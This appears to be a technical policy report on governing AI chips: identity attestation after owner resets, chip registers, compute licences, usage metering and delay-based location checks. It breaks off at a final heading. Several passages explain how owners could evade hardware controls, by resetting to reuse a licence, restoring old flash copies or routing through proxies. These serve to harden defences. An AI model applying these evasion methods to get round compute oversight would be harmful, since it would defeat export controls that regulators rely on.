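The certificate doesn't show when the key changed. In the design published by CHIPS Alliance, every LDevID certificate has the same start date, 1 January 2023. The regulator knows only that the change came after the last reply with the old LDevID and before the first reply with the new one. If the regulator challenges the chip every Monday, it can date the change to within a week.

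The certificate for the First Mutable Code shows whether debugging is on and gives two security version numbers, one from the firmware and one from the fuses. It also contains a single hash of several settings, including the chip's lifecycle state and the owner's firmware-signing keys. If the buyer signs firmware with its own key, this hash changes, but the regulator can't tell from the hash alone which setting changed. To find out, it would have to ask the buyer for its public keys and recompute the hash. The Runtime certificate adds a hash of the firmware now running.

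An overseer can't rule out a reset just because the LDevID is unchanged. A buyer who burns no field entropy keeps the seller's LDevID, and the DOT keys aren't used to derive it.

The certificates that Caliptra generates for these keys also contain a permanent device number that the manufacturer burns into the fuses. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a format for attestation reports with two kinds of device number, one that must never change and one that may change when a device is sold or factory reset. The standard compares the second kind to an LDevID. A regulator can use the permanent number to look up a chip's entry, but because anyone can copy a number, the regulator should accept the reply only if the identity key also matches.

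### What the reset removes

After the reset, the seller's LDevID key is gone, and any log encrypted with keys derived from the same secret can't be read. The regulator can't get the log's contents from the chip or the buyer, and the seller can provide them only if it kept an unencrypted copy.

Reports that the regulator collected before the reset are still good evidence, because their certificates contain the public keys. The regulator can check these reports again years later if it stored them in full, rather than just recording "passed" or "failed". The regulator should also mark the old LDevID as retired. CHIPS Alliance provides no general service for revoking LDevID certificates and suggests that owners keep their own list of valid ones. Without such a list, a verifier might accept a new report signed with a stolen copy of the retired key.

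Some values in the new report cover only the time since the last restart. For example, if the uptime field in the IETF format reads 90,000 seconds, the chip restarted 25 hours ago, and the regulator must rely on earlier reports for anything before that. The format also distinguishes between debugging that is off now and debugging that has been off since the chip started, but the regulator can't tell from either value whether someone used the debug port the day before the restart.

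### A register outside the chip

An owner reset doesn't change the regulator's records. When the chip next responds, the regulator finds the entry for the chip's identity key and adds the new owner key to it. The entry still lists the earlier owners, reports and inspections. A reset therefore can't give a chip a clean record, as long as the identity key is separate from the owner's secrets.

The register also shows who must account for the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that if someone diverts a chip, the latest holder in the chain of custody should be responsible. A seller would then have a strong reason to report the sale, because it would remain responsible for the chip until it did. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using software to search the register for anomalies, such as a chip that belongs to one laboratory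 but is reported to be in use in another region.

Ansari rates chip registries as feasible in the near term, meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Full coverage may be harder to achieve. Avellar and Grunewald warn that including chips re-exported from third countries would require cooperation that some foreign governments and companies may not give. If a resale goes unrecorded, the chip can still prove its identity, but the register will list the wrong owner.

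### Counting resets

Caliptra's implementation of DOT leaves a permanent trace of many ownership changes. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*, the chip burns one fuse each time an owner locks it, unlocks it or disables DOT. A full change of ownership burns two fuses, one when the old owner unlocks the chip and one when the new owner locks it. An odd number of burned fuses means the chip is locked or disabled, and an even number means it is neither.

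With this count, the regulator's entry for the chip might look like this:

| Date | Event | Identity key | Owner key | Burnt ownership fuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The manufacturer registers the chip | K | Factory default | 0 |
| 20 March | The first owner locks the chip | K | L1 | 1 |
| 10 June | The owner reports a sale and unlocks it | K | L1 | 2 |
| 24 June | The buyer locks it, and it answers a challenge | K | L2 | 3 |

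If the next report gives a count of 5 and nobody has told the regulator of another sale, someone has unlocked the chip and locked it again. The owner may have sold the chip without reporting it, or the buyer may have replaced a lost key. The regulator has a reason to ask, but can't tell from the count which happened.

The count also misses some changes. An owner that keeps its key only in temporary storage burns no fuses, and burning field entropy doesn't add to the count either. The default design has 256 ownership fuses, enough for 128 full cycles, and CHIPS Alliance recommends at least 64. Once all the ownership fuses are used, owners can no longer lock the chip, so all later ownership is temporary and uncounted.

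Attestation reports don't necessarily include the count at present. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* describes a command that returns the count to the server's management controller while the chip is in recovery mode. The reply is unsigned and the operator runs the controller, so a regulator who got the count this way would have to trust the operator to report it accurately. For the regulator to verify the count without trusting the operator, the chip would have to include it in a report signed with its attestation key.

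Existing report formats have room for a count of ownership changes but don't require one. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, a version of the IETF format for data-centre devices, requires four fields: the nonce, the debug status, the measurements and an identifier for the profile itself. Uptime, the number of restarts and both kinds of device number are optional. Manufacturers can add up to five fields of their own, preferably no longer than 100 bytes each, and the count would fit in two bytes.

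A regulator that keeps a register of chips' restart counts can compare each new count with the last one. If a chip's count falls from 3 to 2, something is wrong with the chip or the report. The comparison works only if no owner reset can change the count, which rules out a TPM's restart count because a clear returns it to zero. The Open Compute Project describes its optional fields as typically impossible to verify and useful mainly for audits, which is fair for a customer who deals with a chip once and has no reference value for how often it should have restarted.

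An overseer should therefore require accelerators to include a count of owner resets in every signed report, and to store the count where owners can't change it. For chips without a lasting counter, the IETF format offers a weaker alternative, a new value that the chip creates each time it starts. If two reports contain different values, the overseer knows that the chip restarted at least once between them, but not how many times or whether anyone reset it.

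### When a reset replaces the identity

Some resets also replace the keys used for attestation, as the SGX factory reset does for a server's shared keys. The register then shows that a known identity has stopped responding and an unknown one has appeared. Unless something links the two keys, the regulator can't tell whether they belong to one machine or two.

Registering the machine again repairs the record only if the new entry includes that link. A sound procedure would have four steps:

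1. The owner announces the reset, and the machine answers a final challenge with its old key.
2. The owner performs the reset, and the machine generates a new key.
3. A key that survived the reset, such as a processor's factory key in SGX, authenticates the new one.
4. The regulator checks this evidence, adds the new key to the existing entry, and stops accepting the old one.

If no key survives the reset, evidence linking the new key to the machine has to come from outside the machine. An inspector could watch the reset and record the new public key, or the manufacturer could carry out the reset on its own premises. Either option costs more than relying on a surviving key, and the link is only as reliable as whoever made it.

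The register should allow each old identity only one successor and each new identity only one predecessor. If two machines could inherit the same entry, one could later disappear unnoticed because the other would still account for that entry. Until the owner supplies valid evidence linking the old and new identities, the regulator should treat the old one as missing and the new one as unregistered, so that an owner can't gain a clean record by skipping the procedure.

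### Why silence is more serious than erasure

A chip that responds after an owner reset has lost some of its local history, but the regulator can still tell which chip it is and what firmware it is running. If the chip doesn't respond, the regulator can't confirm its identity or firmware, or tell whether it has been reset. The chip may have been smuggled without a reset, or reset and then put in storage by a new owner.

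Most chips that don't respond probably have an innocent explanation. Avellar and Grunewald note that chips can't respond while in transit or in a warehouse. Some chips are being repaired or have lost their network connection. An H100 may be running normally but unable to attest because its operator has turned off confidential-computing mode.

Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips. In a given week, 200 are silent for innocent reasons and 50 because someone has diverted them. These numbers are only illustrative, and the example assumes that every diverted chip is silent. A diverted chip that kept answering would need a location check to expose it. The probability that a silent chip has been diverted is:

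diverted ÷ all silent = 50 ÷ (50 + 200) = 20%

Silence is already useful evidence. Only 0.5% of the registered chips have been diverted, so inspectors who picked chips at random from the register would have to check about 200 to find one diverted chip. If they checked only silent chips, they would have to check about five. But about four in five of the owners they visited would have done nothing wrong.

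Now suppose that owners must report planned resets, shipments and repairs, and that these reports explain nine in ten of the innocent silences. Only 20 innocent chips remain unexplained:

diverted ÷ all unexplained = 50 ÷ (50 + 20) = 71%

The inspectors now have 70 chips to check instead of 250, and about five in seven of those 70 have been diverted. The chips and the number of diversions are unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from honest owners explaining why their chips aren't responding.

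### Notice of planned resets

The owners' reports could be short. Before a planned reset, an owner would report the chip's identity key, the reason for the reset and the date when the chip should respond to challenges again. If the chip was sold, the buyer would separately report its arrival. The regulator could then challenge the chip and check that the owner key and the ownership count had changed as expected.

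The rule shouldn't require the regulator's permission for each reset, since CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* (DOT) presents resale, refurbishment and repair as normal parts of a server's life. Separate notices from seller and buyer would fit DOT, which never requires the two to deal with each other. Owners would also need a way to report emergency resets afterwards, because a company responding to a break-in can't delay a reset to file a notice first.

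According to Avellar and Grunewald, data centres that the Bureau of Industry and Security has approved as "validated end users" must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Two reports a year would be too few for this purpose, because a chip could be missing for almost six months before the next one was due.

A dishonest owner can also submit a notice. If half of the 50 diverted chips had false explanations, the unexplained group would contain 25 diverted chips and 20 that had not been diverted, so the probability that an unexplained chip was diverted would fall from 71% to 56%. The other 25 diverted chips would be among the 205 with explanations. If inspectors checked 20 of those 205 at random, they would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one diverted chip.

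*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes this kind of sampling, in which inspectors choose identifiers at random from the register and the facility has to produce the matching chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that AI chips need server racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so inspectors can easily tell that chips stacked on a table are not operating. Inspectors would still have to power up a few of these chips to confirm their identity keys.

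### When to inspect

One missed challenge is weak evidence of diversion, but the evidence gets stronger the longer a chip is silent. Suppose that owners submit no notices, and that each week half of the innocent chips still silent come back while none of the diverted ones do. After three weeks, 25 of the 200 innocent chips are still silent, and the probability that a silent chip has been diverted has risen from 20% to 67%. The right time limit depends on how long repairs and shipments take, which the regulator could learn from the notices.

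Waiting doesn't help with chips that have failed for good. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, whose operators physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a register of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to ordinary faults, almost as many as the 50 diverted chips in the example. If none of those 45 returned to service, a silent chip would have only a 53% chance of being a diverted one, even after every other chip that hadn't been diverted had come back.

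A regulator should therefore not close a chip's entry just because the owner says the chip is broken. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes verified decommissioning for chips that owners declare inoperable or obsolete, so that nobody can quietly resell them. The regulator could mark a chip as destroyed once an inspector had seen it. If the chip's identity key were used again after that, the regulator would know that the record was wrong.

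Inspectors should also look at how the silent chips are distributed. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a reported $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a customer in China. Ordinary faults would rarely silence that many chips at once. Fifty silent chips belonging to forty owners are probably a mixture of faults and repairs, but if all fifty came from one recent shipment, the regulator would have good reason not to wait three weeks. A power cut could also silence a whole shipment, so the regulator should first ask whether the entire site is offline.

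Site visits are expensive, so when a chip has stopped responding for a long time, the regulator could first ask the owner to send it in. Avellar and Grunewald propose such requests for randomly selected chips. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, and missing the deadline would trigger an investigation or an inspection. The regulator could use the same procedure for a chip that has stopped responding. Staff would have to power up the chip they received and challenge it. If the identity key matched, the regulator could restore the chip's entry to good standing, even if the owner had reset the chip in the meantime.

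## Licences, usage counters and logs after a reset

A register lets a regulator recognise a chip after an owner reset, but it can't stop the chip from computing. Some proposals would have the chip itself compute only as much as a licence permits, count its operations, or log the training runs it takes part in. All of these require the chip to store data between checks, and an owner reset might erase that data. Whether this helps an owner evade the rules depends on what the chip does when its storage is blank.

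### What a compute licence does

Most later work on chip licences builds on two reports from 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, argued that export controls work poorly on their own because they must be very broad to be effective, which harms American firms. According to CNAS's announcement (2024), the report introduced the idea of "on-chip governance", in which security features on the chips themselves would help to manage the risks. A RAND report by Kulp and colleagues also proposed licensing, with three components that O'Gara and colleagues use as their framework: a licence that states how much work a chip may do, a meter that measures the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. According to Ansari, a GPU without a current licence would run at 1% of its normal performance under RAND's scheme.

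The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip checks the licence itself, without a live connection to the regulator. The licence is a small signed file, separate from the export licence that lets a company ship the chip. Customers of Intel's On Demand programme already buy similar licences to unlock extra functions in chips they own.

Proposals differ in what a usage counter would measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would give each chip a budget of arithmetic operations, which a national regulator or treaty body could renew or refuse. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they track how long the chip has been in use. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

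Petrie's design has four steps:

1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in permanent storage for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence's ID number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. It records the ID number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
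4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

The licence has to include the chip's own ID, or one file could unlock thousands of chips. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key from changes.

### One licence, 1,800 units

Consider a simpler and weaker design. A licence permits 1,000 units of computing, and the chip counts the units it has used in memory that an owner reset erases. The chip runs as long as:

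units used < 1,000

After 900 units, the owner resets the chip. The counter reads zero and the owner still has the licence file, so the chip treats the licence as unused. After another 900 units, one licence has yielded 1,800. The owner can repeat this indefinitely without forging a signature or tampering with the hardware. Ten resets would give 9,900 units from a single licence.

If the chip stores the number of units remaining, an erased meter reads zero and the chip halts. But if the reset also erased the record of used licences, the owner can load the same licence file again and add another 1,000 units. Petrie's design would have the same weakness if an owner could erase the highest ID number used, since every old licence has a number above zero. To make a design safe, designers have to consider what each stored value, not only the meter, means when it is blank.

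#### A counter that only goes up

One remedy is to store the count where an owner reset cannot erase it. Petrie suggests recording it in spare fuses, as chips already do with the minimum firmware version. Suppose a licence allows 1,000 units and the chip burns one fuse for every 100 used. After 900 units, the chip has burnt nine fuses. They stay burnt after a reset, so the owner still has only 100 units left.

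Ten fuses per licence is a lot, as Petrie guesses that a current chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Burning one fuse per licence, to mark it as used, would take fewer. The meter could then stay in working memory, and the owner would lose the last 100 units in the reset. Even so, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years could accept a new licence only every 18 days. If the regulator wanted to stop the chip, it might have to wait that long for the current licence to run out.

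For new chips, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a counter with about 2,000 antifuses, enough for daily licences over five years. A high voltage makes a permanent connection in an antifuse, whereas a fuse works by breaking one. An attacker might cut off the high voltage to stop the counter from advancing, so the chip should confirm that the antifuse's bit has changed before it grants the allowance.

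#### A licence tied to a reset count

The regulator could instead write a reset count into each licence. The chip would keep its own count of owner resets in fuses and accept a licence only if the two numbers matched. Suppose both are 3 when the regulator signs the licence. An owner reset then raises the chip's count to 4, the licence no longer matches, and the owner has to request another. The chip burns a fuse only when it is reset, so a few dozen fuses might last its lifetime.

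Every operation that can wipe the meter has to raise this count. Caliptra's ownership fuses would not be enough on their own. If the chip encrypted its meter under a key that depended on field entropy, an owner could make the meter unreadable by burning new field entropy, without raising the ownership count. The chip must also burn the fuse before it erases anything. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power between the two steps and get a blank meter with the count still at 3.

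#### A licence tied to a nonce

In Petrie's off-switch design, the chip generates a random nonce and the regulator signs a licence for that nonce only. The chip's allowance starts at zero every time it powers on, so it has none after a reset. It also has a new nonce, which the old licence doesn't match. Petrie calculates that the probability of a new 128-bit nonce matching any of 36 trillion earlier licences is about 10⁻²⁵. The chip must also discard a nonce once it has accepted a licence for it, or the owner could submit the same licence twice.

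Petrie would put this check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each would control a simple but essential job, such as routing data, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. The blocks would stop the chip unless they had recently received permission, because a regulator can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet.

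The firmware design from 2024 has a similar fallback for chips without secure storage. Each time such a chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, which the owner forwards to the regulator to sign. The chip keeps no record of past licences, so a reset has none to erase.

Here is how the designs compare if the owner resets the chip after 900 units and then continues until it stops, or for another 900 units:

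| Design | Allowance after the reset | Total from one licence |
|---|---|---|
| Erasable count of units used | 1,000 | 1,800, and more after further resets |
| Count of units used, in fuses | 100 | 1,000 |
| Licence tied to a reset count | None | 900 |
| Licence tied to a nonce | None | 900 |

### Where blank storage means permission

Erasure helps an evader only where the chip, or whoever reads its reports, treats blank storage as permission. The same reset can therefore defeat one licensing scheme and merely inconvenience the users of another:

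| Stored value | Meaning when blank | What erasing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Units used | Nothing used yet | Restores the full allowance |
| Units remaining | Nothing left | Halts the chip |
| Highest licence number used | No licence used yet | Makes old licences valid again |
| Nonce | No request pending | Makes old licences useless |
| Clock | The earliest possible date | Makes expired licences valid again |
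| Minimum firmware version | Every signed version allowed | Lets old firmware run |

Licences that end on a particular date depend on the chip's clock. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) relies on a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date to govern AI agents that are already in use. In each period, people affected by an agent would register support or objections, and a favourable result would release computing power for the next period. An owner reset that set the chip's clock back, as a TPM clear does, could make last period's licence valid again. The budget would still limit the agent if the chip's record of computing used survived the reset. A designer could also prevent the chip from working after a reset until it received a signed statement of the current time.

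Firmware is the most serious case, because it may contain the licence check. If a manufacturer uses an update to add licensing to chips it has already sold, and its baseline under DOT is older than that update, an owner could use a change of ownership to return to genuine firmware that does not check for a licence. None of the three remedies would help if they depended on the newer firmware. Petrie recommends raising the minimum version when the licensing firmware is first installed and including the new minimum in attestation reports. On a chip with DOT, the new minimum would also have to persist through changes of ownership.

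### Restoring an old copy

An owner can also restore old data to the storage. Petrie calls this a replay attack, and a chip that halts when its storage is blank can still be vulnerable to it.

Suppose the chip stores its count of remaining units in ordinary flash memory on the circuit board. The owner can copy the flash when the count is 1,000, use 900 units, and then write the copy back to restore the count to 1,000. Signing the count doesn't prevent this, because the old copy has a genuine signature, and neither does encrypting it, because the owner can copy the data without reading it.

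To detect the old copy, the chip needs a value that the owner can't roll back. It could number each record and keep the latest number in an internal monotonic counter. If the counter is at 58 and the flash contains record 57, the chip refuses to run. It must also refuse if the flash contains no record, because otherwise the owner could bypass the check by erasing the record instead of restoring an old one.

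Another solution is to keep the allowance only in working memory, which leaves nothing to restore once the power is off. The 2024 firmware design does this, so the owner loses the unused part of a licence at every shutdown. Petrie explains that preserving it safely would require permanent memory that only the chip could rewrite.

Restoring an old copy of the flash can't mend burnt fuses, so usage recorded in fuses is safe. The reset count gives no protection by itself. Writing back an old copy isn't a reset, so the count stays at 3 and the licence still matches. A designer who relied on the count and kept the meter in flash would also need numbered records. A nonce gives protection if it and the allowance exist only inside the chip. If both were in outside flash, the owner could save and restore them together.

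### Usage counters and training logs

Under some proposals, a chip would only report how much work it has done. In what O'Gara and colleagues call compute accounting, the chip signs its meter readings so that a regulator can check how much computing a training run used. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that regulators still rely on developers' own figures for this total.

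A reset can make such a count misleading even if the chip never halts. Suppose a run takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the operator resets every chip halfway through. At the end, the meters add up to 0.6 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. If the regulator had a signed reading from just before the reset, it could add the two halves:

total = last reading before the reset + reading now

Without the earlier reading, a count of resets in the final report would at least show that something was missing.

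The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. They might be adequate for domestic rules and cooperative cloud companies. For international verification, Ansari prefers a separate processor that monitors the accelerator.

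#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Proposals for such a processor are called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version as a basis for international agreements on AI. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the engineering. A "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator and check its work against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. Changing the rules later would require the approval of parties named in advance.

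In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor's part of the system, so the processor could check the work without relying on the accelerator's reports. A modified network card might do this job, which would let other companies add the system to existing accelerators. According to Ansari, the designers suggest basing the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra. If a manufacturer did so, the rules on what those designs erase at a change of ownership would also affect the oversight state.

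Petrie and Aarne describe a way to log training, based on earlier work by Shavit. At random moments, the system takes a snapshot of the accelerator's memory and stores a hash of it in secure hardware. The developer keeps the full snapshots and hands them over in a later audit, together with the code and training data that show how the memory changed from one snapshot to the next. The auditor checks that each snapshot matches its hash, so the developer can't alter the snapshots afterwards to invent a different history.

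#### What to copy before a reset

The hashes are small enough to copy out easily before a reset. A 256-bit hash takes 32 bytes, so a year of hourly snapshots would produce about 280 kilobytes of hashes per chip. The chip should number and sign each hash so that an auditor can tell if one is missing or altered.

The snapshots are much larger. One from an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory could be up to 80 gigabytes, and the developer would probably keep it on an encrypted disk. If the developer later sold the servers and followed the usual advice to destroy the encryption keys, the snapshots would become unreadable, but the hashes would survive. An auditor could then confirm that a log had existed but couldn't check any of the training. A rule about keeping logs should therefore cover the snapshots, code and training data as well as the chip's own records.

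An empty log may mean that the chip was idle, that someone erased the log, or that someone ran software that never wrote to it. Software-based records already have this last problem. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, two companies that Petrie and Aarne discuss, are developing systems that use hardware security features to produce credible records of how a developer trained a model, but these systems don't stop the developer from running other programs without them. A usage total that no owner can reset would help auditors detect erased or missing records. If the total rose by 900 units between two audits and the logs accounted for only 600, the auditor could ask about the other 300.

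### Costs for honest owners

A reset that cancels a chip's licence affects honest owners as well as evaders. If a chip crashes at a random moment and loses its remaining allowance, the owner loses half a licence on average. With weekly licences, an owner whose chip crashed once a month would lose about 3.5 days' allowance, or 12% of the month. With daily licences, the owner would lose half a day, or less than 2%, but would have to renew seven times as often. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a licence should be.

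The regulator could restore the lost units if the chip signed a usage report before the reset. In the example, the report would show 900 units used and the regulator would issue a new licence for 100. A crash gives no warning, so the regulator would rely on the last routine report. Suppose the chip reports every 100 units and its last report shows 800 used. The true figure is between 800 and 900. If the regulator restores 200 units, an owner who faked the crash could gain almost 100. If it restores 100, nobody gains by faking, and an honest owner loses at most 100. More frequent reports would reduce both the possible gain from faking and the possible loss to an honest owner.

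Power cuts would be harder to deal with under the nonce scheme. Each of Petrie's security blocks has its own nonce and needs its own licence, so a data centre with 10,000 chips of 1,000 blocks each would need ten million new licences to recover fully from a power cut. Petrie suggests making licences last for days to give owners time to repair a broken connection to the regulator. That helps only while the chips stay on, since a power cut returns every allowance to zero. Petrie also suggests satellite links or storage devices sent by courier, which would still work after a power cut, though more slowly.

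Frequent resets could weaken one of the designs. Petrie sketches a security block that uses no cryptography, in case someone breaks the algorithms. It holds 10,000 secret bits that the regulator also knows, and each licence reveals up to 50 of them. Petrie assumes about 100 licences in five years, which would expose at most half the bits. An attacker would then need some 33 million guesses to fake a licence, or about a year at one guess per second. But every reset requires another licence, and 200 licences might reveal all the bits. Anyone who had kept the old licences could then make new ones.

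Designs that preserve the meter through a reset have to write to permanent memory, which wears out. If a flash cell tolerates 100,000 rewrites, a chip that updated the same cell every second would wear it out in just over a day. Updating it once an hour would take more than eleven years, but an owner could then cut the power after 59 minutes and none of that use would be counted. The chip can prevent this by deducting each hour from the allowance before the hour begins, although an honest owner then loses up to an hour's allowance in a crash.

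A licence for a failed accelerator won't work in its replacement, so the owner needs a new one and the regulator should stop issuing licences for the old chip. A technician who replaces only the flash memory may leave the accelerator with blank or outdated records, and a well-designed chip won't run with either. Repair shops would therefore need short-term test licences. Petrie would have the chip compare several meters to detect tampering and discard the remaining allowance if they disagree, but a broken meter is hard to distinguish from a sabotaged one, so an owner could lose the allowance because of a fault.

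Owners might also stockpile licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. If this evidence exists only on the chip, an owner who resets before sending it can't show that the old licences were used. Honest owners would therefore need to save copies of both their training logs and their licence records before a planned reset.

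### How close the designs are to use

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could produce a proof of concept for firmware licensing in three months and a more robust version in six. The chip would need to verify its firmware, refuse old versions and have some permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 meets these conditions, although it doesn't show how much of the secure memory is free. Firmware schemes are vulnerable to physical attack. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also describes firmware as quick to introduce but vulnerable to well-funded attackers.

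In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering, hardware-enforced licences, embedded off-switches and flexHEG as needing research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites the CNAS report's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use after another 4 years.

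Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure using a different method. They guess that adding flexHEG hardware to all leading accelerators would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which explains their interest in network cards and other parts that could go into existing servers. A flexHEG prototype exists, but it measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside and doesn't control what the chip may do.

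These estimates are compatible because they refer to different levels of security. A firmware licence could make stolen chips useless to a buyer without specialist skills, and could be available years before a mechanism that would withstand a government's engineers. Both need the same protection against resets.

### Foster's planned licensing bill

Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and require each chip to verify its licence first, Infobae reported in November 2026. Reuters had already reported in May 2025 that Foster was preparing a bill to track chips after their sale and stop them from starting up without the proper export licence.

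The Chip Security Act, which Foster introduced with the Republican Bill Huizenga, covers only the tracking. Tracking could reveal that someone had diverted a chip, but the act provides no way to disable it. A House committee passed the act unanimously, and by November 2026 it was a candidate for the annual defence bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*.

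Press accounts differ on when the chip would check its licence under the new bill. Infobae reports that it would check before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that it would check before running at all. A smuggler could avoid a check that happens only on connection by keeping the chip off the network. If the chip checked only at start-up, it could run on one licence for years without restarting. Petrie's meter closes that gap by making the chip stop when its allowance runs out.

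A licensing law would also need to cover resets. It could require that a chip with blank or outdated records has no permission to run, and that no owner reset or change of ownership can restore firmware that lacks the licence check. It would need to set a deadline for the regulator to replace a licence lost in a legitimate reset, because the owner's chips cannot run until the licence is replaced.

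## Checking where a chip is

Foster's licensing bill is still a plan, but Congress is close to requiring a simpler use of chip identity, checking which country a chip is in. False paperwork can get a shipment past export controls. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). A chip can sign a nonce in China just as well as in Singapore, so the chips in such a shipment could still pass an identity check. The overseer has to time the reply to learn where a chip is.

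### From delay to distance

The overseer, or a company it trusts, runs a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer. The chip signs the nonce and returns it, and the server stops the timer. The signal has had to cover the distance between them twice, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 ms means the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip isn't in China, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away.

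The server uses only its own clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock. The nonce must be unpredictable. If an operator knew Tuesday's nonce on Monday, a chip in Shenzhen could sign it in advance and a laptop in Singapore could return the signature on time.

Fibre isn't the fastest possible link. Microwave links carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and an overseer who expects a well-funded smuggler should use that figure instead. For a server in Singapore, the two speeds give these limits:

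| Round trip | Limit with fibre | Limit at the speed of light | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km | Yes |

The measured time also includes the chip's signing time. With the fibre figure, each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit, so a chip that needed 40 ms to sign could never show that it was outside China. The overseer could safely subtract only the shortest possible signing time. If it subtracted 6 ms and an owner got the chip to sign in 4 ms, the chip could be 200 km beyond the calculated limit.

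In a better design, the chip and the server would first agree on a temporary key, which the chip would authenticate with its attestation key. The server would then time a quick exchange that uses only the temporary key. The temporary key would also have to stay in protected hardware, because an operator who could read it could copy it to a laptop beside the server.

### Why extra delay can't bring a chip closer

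Real networks are slower than the formula assumes. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the server, but the cable between them takes a 700 km route and the network equipment adds 1 ms to the round trip. The round trip then takes 8 ms, so the formula places the chip within 800 km of the server, which is correct but much less precise than the actual distance. The overseer can narrow the area by repeating the measurement at quiet times and keeping the shortest result, or by using several servers and finding where their circles overlap.

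An owner who delays a chip's replies only makes the circles larger. A distant chip could look close only if its reply travelled faster than light. The owner can therefore use delay to stop the overseer from confirming that a chip is in a permitted place, but not to create a false confirmation.

This is an advantage over internet addresses, which an operator can disguise with a proxy, a server that forwards traffic under its own address. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava warned that the hardware might be elsewhere, with its traffic only passing through China. A smuggler would want a proxy in Singapore for a chip in Shenzhen. A timed check would expose this, because forwarding the nonce about 2,600 km to Shenzhen and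 returning the signature would take at least 26 ms over fibre, and at least 17 ms over any link.

The guarantee covers only the upper limit on a chip's distance from a server. An overseer could instead estimate the chip's position from how delay usually varies with distance on each route. This is more precise when everyone is honest, but indirect network routes can make the estimate wrong, and an owner can shift it by delaying replies to some servers more than others. An overseer might use estimates to decide where to look first and rely on upper limits for evidence.

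Satellite positioning signals are weak inside buildings, and people can imitate them with inexpensive transmitters. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared several methods and considered delay-based ones the most promising. It estimated that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. A separate memo with the same title drew on interviews with seven academics and also judged the method practical for enforcing export controls.

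### Whose key signs, and what a reset changes

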